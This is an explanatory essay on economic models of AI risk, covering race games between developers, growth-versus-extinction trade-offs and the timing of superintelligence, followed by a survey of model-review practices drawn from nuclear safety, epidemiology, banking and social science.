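Executives' public statements seldom show which game they think they are playing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all competitors would pause too. That answer fits a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to pause if the others do. Amodei said he would prefer that outcome, which is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma. He added that an enforceable agreement, which players in a prisoner's dilemma would need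 in order to pause, was very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* also examines how much trust firms need in a stag hunt. Each firm can stop developing for good but suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, racing forever and stopping together are both possible. If trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile and an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely.

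Faster detection can make a race harder to stop before it makes stopping easier. In one example, disaster comes after a year of racing on average, and each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms may still stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, a firm is better off stopping first. The example is extreme, but it shows how a modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an agreement that depended on both firms stopping at once.

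Another result is that firms stop racing earlier when the technology is more dangerous, if stopping removes the risk. But if the risk from existing technology continues forever, raising it by the same amount at every level of technology makes firms race for longer, because they have a shorter expected future to protect.

Experiments can test whether people behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices reflected early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only their attitudes to risk. This supports the assumption that caution depends on what rivals do.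 However, a participant's unsafe choices put only that participant at risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Race models explain why developers might take more risk than they would like, but they don't show how much risk would be acceptable if a single authority could decide for everyone. Jones (2024) asks in *The AI Dilemma* when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI might speed up growth but might also cause extinction. A summary by Markus’ Academy (2023), an online lecture series, describes two models in which a social planner chooses whether to use AI.

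Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, carries a 1% risk of extinction a year, and can be switched off safely at any time. People today value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then gains them 10% of a year's consumption, while a 1% chance of losing something worth six times a year's consumption is an expected loss of 6%, so they should continue. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more valuable in comparison. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

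How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter when γ is 2 and an eighth when γ is 3.

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
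| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Changing γ from 1 to 2 reduces the acceptable risk from one in three to less than one in twenty. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never start, whatever γ is, because the expected loss of 12% is already greater than the gain of 10%.

The growth rate and the yearly risk are factual questions, although both are in dispute. γ is harder to classify. Economists can estimate it from how people trade money against risk, but nobody has made such choices with 55 times today's income. The calculation also counts extinction only as the loss of the people alive at the time. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing should accept less risk. Data on wages or spending won't resolve that disagreement, because it is ethical.

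A planner who would refuse even a 5% risk of extinction for the sake of wealth might accept a much larger one for medical advances that lengthen lives. Suppose people expect to live another 40 years and could have 80 if AI cured enough diseases. If they care only about how long they live, they should accept a single gamble with up to a 50% risk of extinction. If they discount future years at 2% a year and face a constant yearly chance of death, the limit is about 28%. γ no longer matters, because people are risking years of life to gain more years of life.

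The choice the planner faces is also a structural assumption. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of Jones's paper, also calculated how long society should pause before deploying AI. According to a note from August 2025, the code had found local rather than global optima, and a corrected version makes a pause worthwhile in some of the cases.

### Can faster growth be safer?

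The calculation above assumes that stopping is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops developing stays exposed to them. For example, a world sent back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

Their simplest model has no economics in it. The yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through every level once. Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.5% a year. If this takes 50 years, the total risk is 22%. At twice the speed it takes 25 years and the total is 12%. If no safe stage ever comes, disaster is certain at any speed, so acceleration doesn't make it more likely.

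This doesn't explain why a safe stage should come at all, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the risk. As people get richer, spending on safety becomes less of a sacrifice and they have more to lose from a disaster. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls fast enough that humanity may survive indefinitely. This quick loss of value, which makes the planner in Jones's framework stop early, makes this planner spend more on safety. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

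The conclusion depends on safety arriving sooner when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, so the yearly risk at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the yearly risks add up to 2, and the chance of survival is e⁻², or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. In the pacing model, too, safety advances at a fixed rate that the firms can't change. People who cite these two papers for opposite policies may therefore disagree only about how much of safety research depends on having more advanced AI to study and work with.

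Two other assumptions limit what the growth result implies for AI. The first is that all technology accelerates together, so the result doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safer. The second is that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from each new experiment instead, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and rushing may make each one more dangerous.

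The growth model's reliance on a planner is another weakness. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argued that fear of rivals can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. If so, higher income won't make them much safer until they can agree, which is the same problem as in the race models.

### Whose lives count?

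Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, approached the timing of superintelligence differently in 2026. He mainly considered the interests of people who are already alive and will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes. He argued that, for them, developing superintelligence is like a risky operation for a fatal illness, and even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

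Whether to delay superintelligence depends partly on how much the delay would reduce the risk. Suppose 0.8% of people die each year, superintelligence would save everyone still alive, and launching it now has a 20% chance of killing them all. If the launch is delayed by a year, 0.8% of people die before it and lose their 80% chance of being saved. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.64 percentage points. In this example, people should wait while safety research reduces the risk faster than that each year, and launch once it slows below that rate. Whether a pause would bring that much progress is a factual question, and so is whether superintelligence would extend lives at all.

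The main objection is an ethical one, that the calculation leaves out future people. If there could be 100 of them for every person alive now, and their lives count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk by only about 0.006 percentage points. Someone who rejects obligations to people who may never exist can keep the higher threshold. But many people alive today also want their grandchildren and their culture to survive them, so even a calculation restricted to their interests may have to include more than the length of their own lives.

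## Which review practices catch a misleading model?

Reviewers can find many of the faults described so far, but they can't settle whose lives a model should count. Models of AI risk are too new to show which checks work best. Nuclear engineers, epidemiologists, social scientists and banks have reviewed influential models for longer, although little of what they have learned comes from controlled experiments.

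### Varying everything at once

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, which can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a disaster happens only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing, so the risk is 1%. Raising only one of these chances to 90% brings the risk to 9%, but raising both brings it to 81%.

Global sensitivity analysis changes all the uncertain inputs together over many runs, and then works out how much each one contributes to the spread of results. A common measure is the Sobol index:

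Sᵢ = Vᵢ / V

V is the variance of the results, a measure of their spread. To find Vᵢ, the analyst holds input i at one value, averages the results over all the other inputs, and calculates how much this average varies as input i changes. In the earlier example of a catastrophe with four independent stages, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, each stage has an index of about 10%. The four indices add up to 41%, and the other 59% of the variance comes from combinations of stages. Learning the probability of a single stage would therefore, on average, leave most of the uncertainty.

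The British government relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, when it planned its response to COVID-19 in March and April 2020. The program has 940 inputs. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested 60 of them, narrowed these down to 19, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolate. These are therefore the first inputs to measure more accurately for a better forecast.

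In the first scenario, Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. The runs still clearly underpredicted the actual deaths, and the second scenario, which used the report's most pessimistic settings, also fitted them poorly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that the epidemic must have started earlier than the report had assumed. Varying the 19 inputs could not have corrected this, because they did not include the starting conditions.

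In their manifesto *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) recommend varying a model's equations as well as its numbers. When three of them did this for forecasts of how much farmland will need irrigation, the estimates varied more than fivefold. By contrast, Imperial College's modellers varied only one input to produce their range of 410,000 to 550,000 British Covid deaths if the government did nothing.

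A sensitivity analysis can also show that most of a model's detail is irrelevant. The US Department of Energy built a model with 286 sub-models to assess a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Saltelli and colleagues point out that the model's size was pointless because nobody knew to within a factor of 1,000 how long water would take to seep down to the waste.

### Changing the structure and testing extremes

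Edeling and colleagues tested CovidSim's parameters but not its equations. Bates had complained that reviewers of AI risk estimates also check the parameters and neglect the structure. A structural test replaces an equation, adds a missing link or rebuilds the model in another form. It can reveal faults that no choice of inputs would, such as the lack of a link from AI to new ideas in Acemoglu's growth formula.

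A computer can draw thousands of input values from a range, but nobody has a complete list of possible model structures. Someone has to think of each alternative, so a structural test works best when the reviewer disagrees with the author about how the world works. Adding structure doesn't always make a model more reliable. In Saltelli and colleagues' example from HIV research, a simple model that focused on promiscuity was more reliable than a more elaborate one that used the frequency of sex.

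Jay Forrester and Peter Senge, who modelled companies and other social systems, described a quicker test in 1980. The reviewer sets an input to an extreme value for which the right answer is obvious, and checks whether the equation gives it. For example, a factory with no stock and no workers must ship nothing. People often know more about extremes than about the conditions between them.

The equation for software research in the growth models is easy to test this way. Ho and Whitfill imagined infinitely many researchers, but a finite number is enough. If λ is 0.5, the equation implies that a million times as many researchers would finish a year's work in less than nine hours, and many AI experiments take longer than that to run. This check takes a few minutes and requires no data. However, it doesn't show how many researchers it takes before the equation stops working, and an author can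 sometimes answer that the other inputs should have changed too, as the AI 2027 forecasters did about the 15-nanosecond starting horizon.

### Comparing a model with the record

A backcast can reveal errors in assumptions that nobody thought to vary, as the comparison with real deaths did for CovidSim. Passing a backcast is weaker evidence than failing one, since a model can fit the past and still fail later, as von Foerster's population curve did after matching two thousand years of history.

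For rare disasters, the record may be too short to test a model. WASH-1400, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first full study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. It estimated that a reactor's core had about a one in 20,000 chance of melting each year, and said this might be wrong by a factor of five. By 1978 large commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 300 years without a melt. That record fit the estimate, but it would also have had a 74% chance of occurring if the true rate had been one in 1,000.

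Reviewers therefore had to examine how the study had reached its estimate. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had derived some inputs from only a few data points and had not carried every uncertainty through to the final result. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one fault, such as bad maintenance, disables two pumps at once. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Norman Rasmussen, the study's leader, agreed about the uncertainty.

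Engineers had encountered the problem of common causes before. In 1965, a government contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶. Bartel (2016) notes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that, at the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. Officials rejected the numbers as absurd, in effect applying an extreme-condition test.

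The electricity industry defended WASH-1400's estimate in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which argued that the estimate was probably too pessimistic and that, if it was too optimistic, it was off by less than a factor of four. In March 1979, six months after Lewis and colleagues reported, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. If the rate had been one in 20,000, the chance of a meltdown so early in the industry's history would have been about 2%. That supports the reviewers' doubts, but one accident is too little evidence to correct the estimate.

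WASH-1400 was more successful at ranking the causes of accidents. It identified small coolant leaks and human error as major dangers, and Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators weren't giving these dangers enough attention. Both later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important sequence of events. A review that gives a model a single overall grade can hide the fact that the model is better at some tasks than others.

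Grading predictions on a schedule prevents an author from fitting the model to the outcomes. The best evidence for this practice comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists have improved their models by testing millions of forecasts. Frequent feedback can also make subjective probabilities reliable. Lewis and colleagues give the example of horse racing, where the final odds closely match the results over the long run.

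AI forecasters can't test millions of predictions, but they can check their models' inputs every year without waiting for the forecast date. Yearly checks on algorithmic progress would probably have revealed the error in Cotra's model well before Crox published his report card in 2025.

### Letting other people object

Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" because even experts struggled to follow a calculation through it. Some readers mistook its medians for means and thought it predicted fewer failures than it did. WASH-1400 also smoothed its results by adding 10% of the probability of neighbouring accident categories to each category. The reviewers called this arbitrary and wrong. The smoothing had slightly raised the estimated risk, and they remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. Critics look harder for errors that favour the other side,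 so a model needs reviewers with different opinions.

Publishing the code makes a calculation easier to follow, but it doesn't guarantee that other people can run it. Edeling and colleagues could reproduce the results of CovidSim's original version exactly on a cloud computing service, but not on a Linux machine. Someone also has to look for errors, and a bounty gives people a reason to do so. The AI Futures Project's two $500 awards bought corrections that moved a median forecast by more than two years. That was good value, but two awards are little evidence of how well bounties work in general.

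Reviewers also need the power to get a model changed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which it defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge requires competence, influence and the right incentives. Lewis and colleagues had all three. They included past critics and past defenders of WASH-1400, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. An unpaid blogger who reviews an AI forecast may have the competence but has to rely on the author's goodwill to get it changed.

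The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2026. The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge but sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, although the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another bank regulator, announced plans to ask for information about how banks use them.

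The new guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so a bank could treat a chain of six multiplied probabilities as outside its scope. The exclusion makes sense for routine sums but not for arguments about AI risk, where one line of multiplication can be as influential as a large simulation. The guidance also warns that even a sound and accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. That warning fits arguments about AI risk well and is close to Pfleiderer's complaint about chameleons.

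### Many teams, one question

A single team can't easily discover how much its results depend on its own habits. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. All the decisions that Breznau and colleagues could identify in the teams' work explained less than 5% of this variation.

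Something similar has happened in other fields. Twenty-nine analyses of whether football referees are biased against darker-skinned players each used a different statistical model. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that 70 teams studied one set of brain scans and no two prepared the data the same way.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the immigration result is less alarming than it sounds. The teams could choose among six measures of support for social policies and several measures of immigration, so they were testing different hypotheses. Most of their estimates were close to zero, in line with an earlier published study, and much of the variation was among estimates by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common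 situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They weren't trying to replicate the earlier study or find the best test.

Engzell's objection makes the results less worrying for social science, but it strengthens the lesson for AI forecasting, where the questions are often vaguer. Teams that forecast "transformative AI" may disagree because they have different events in mind. An organiser would have to define the event precisely before the teams start and keep them from seeing one another's code.

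The teams also have to use different methods. German engineers did their own study of a reactor after WASH-1400 and got similar results, but they used similar techniques and could have repeated some of the same mistakes. The estimates of whether AI research could accelerate itself share this weakness because they all use Jones's equation.

### Who framed the model, and why?

Saltelli and colleagues argue that a model's results partly reflect its developers' interests and training. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers used a shoreline erosion model to support assessments of beach projects. The model couldn't realistically predict how waves erode a beach, and it was easy to manipulate to make a project look worthwhile. They argue that a fairer assessment would have considered how extreme storms dominate erosion.

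A reviewer audits a model's framing by asking who commissioned it, who chose the outcome it measures, and what it leaves out. The Atomic Energy Commission, which began WASH-1400, was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Gamblers know poker odds almost exactly, so the comparison made a very uncertain estimate sound precise. The executive summary, the part most people read, also did not convey the full consequences of an accident, which could include delayed cancers and contaminated land.

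Someone auditing a model of AI risk might ask why a forecast predicts when a dangerous ability will arrive but not how well prepared governments will be by then, or why a calculation of acceptable risk counts only people who are already alive. The answers indicate which assumptions deserve the closest inspection, and they can reveal that a dispute presented as technical is partly about values. They don't prove a model wrong, since a company with money at stake can still calculate correctly.

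### Matching checks to errors

The table matches each practice to a fault in one of the AI models. Critics found some of these faults in the way described and could have found the others that way too.

| Practice | Fault | How the practice reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global sensitivity analysis | The AI 2027 timelines model fixed the reduction per doubling at 10% | Varying it from 5% to 15% moves the date by nearly two years |
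| Changing the structure | Acemoglu's growth formula had no feedback from AI to new ideas | Adding the link allows growth to accelerate |
| Extreme-condition test | The software research equation ignored the time experiments take | A huge workforce finishes a year's research in hours |
| Backcast | In the AI 2027 timelines model, past research was slower than research without AI | Running the model backwards gives the impossible speed |
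| Open code with a bounty | A faulty average in the AI 2027 code caused that impossible speed | Outsiders can compare the formula with its purpose |
| Scheduled grading | Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too low | New measurements soon diverge from it |
| Independent teams | The 50% figures for the four survival layers may ignore overlaps | A team that divides the layers differently gets 9.4% or 10.4% instead of 6.25% |

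Backcasting and code inspection can work together. A backcast revealed a problem with the AI 2027 timelines model, and the cause was found in the code. Sensitivity analysis can mislead if the ranges are too narrow, as the range for algorithmic progress in Cotra's sources was.

### Nuclear methods for AI

WASH-1400's method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, has become a standard tool for nuclear regulators. Analysts list what can go wrong, then estimate how likely each event is and what would follow. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply the method to general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They argue that developers often test selectively, fail to document their assumptions about which risks matter, and make no serious attempt to trace all the ways a system could harm society. Their workbook guides developers, evaluators and regulators through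 the possible harms and combines the results into a report card with overall risk estimates.

The 1978 review of WASH-1400 supports part of this plan. Lewis and colleagues praised the method because it maps how accidents unfold and shows which risks deserve the most research. They thought it could be useful even when analysts knew only upper and lower limits for some numbers. But they advised against using it to calculate absolute probabilities without adequate data, and Wisakanto and colleagues want absolute estimates that people can compare when deciding what to do with an AI system.

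Engineers can look up how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems deceiving their overseers or governments ignoring a warning. One of the 1978 reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could establish with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience, and reactors are much better understood than AI. For now, the workbook's list of possible harms is probably more trustworthy than its totals. The list would also help reviewers notice a missing harm.

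### What reviewers miss, and what review costs

None of these practices reliably catches a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Sensitivity analysis varies what is already in the model, and a structural test needs someone to suggest an alternative. Early in the pandemic, researchers were surprised that some people and events spread COVID-19 to unusually many others. Lewis and colleagues wrote that a list of accident sequences can never be complete in a mathematical sense, and some members of the group had a "nagging uncertainty" that something important would turn up.

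Grading can reveal that a model is missing a mechanism, as METR's report did for the AI Futures Model, but only after that mechanism has affected the data. For a catastrophe that happens only once, this warning may come too late or never.

Review also takes a lot of time, people and computing. Seven experts spent a year reviewing WASH-1400, and Breznau and colleagues needed 161 researchers to study one hypothesis. Edeling and colleagues used a supercomputer for their 6,000 runs of CovidSim and still couldn't have varied all its inputs. A model of AI progress may be out of date before such a review is finished.

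Some drawbacks of review are harder to measure. Lewis and colleagues found that serious comments on reactor safety got lost among many careless ones, and that some of the regulator's staff had developed a "siege mentality" and kept defending an indefensible calculation. A harsh verdict can also lead people to overlook a model's useful findings. In January 1979 newspapers reported that the regulator considered WASH-1400 unreliable, although the study contained a warning about the kind of accident that happened two months later.

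The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests matching the depth of a review to how much depends on the model. An author who uses a toy model to explain an idea can test the model at extreme values in an afternoon. A government that wants to base a law on a forecast has good reason to pay for a second team and to give the reviewers access to the code and the authority to demand changes.
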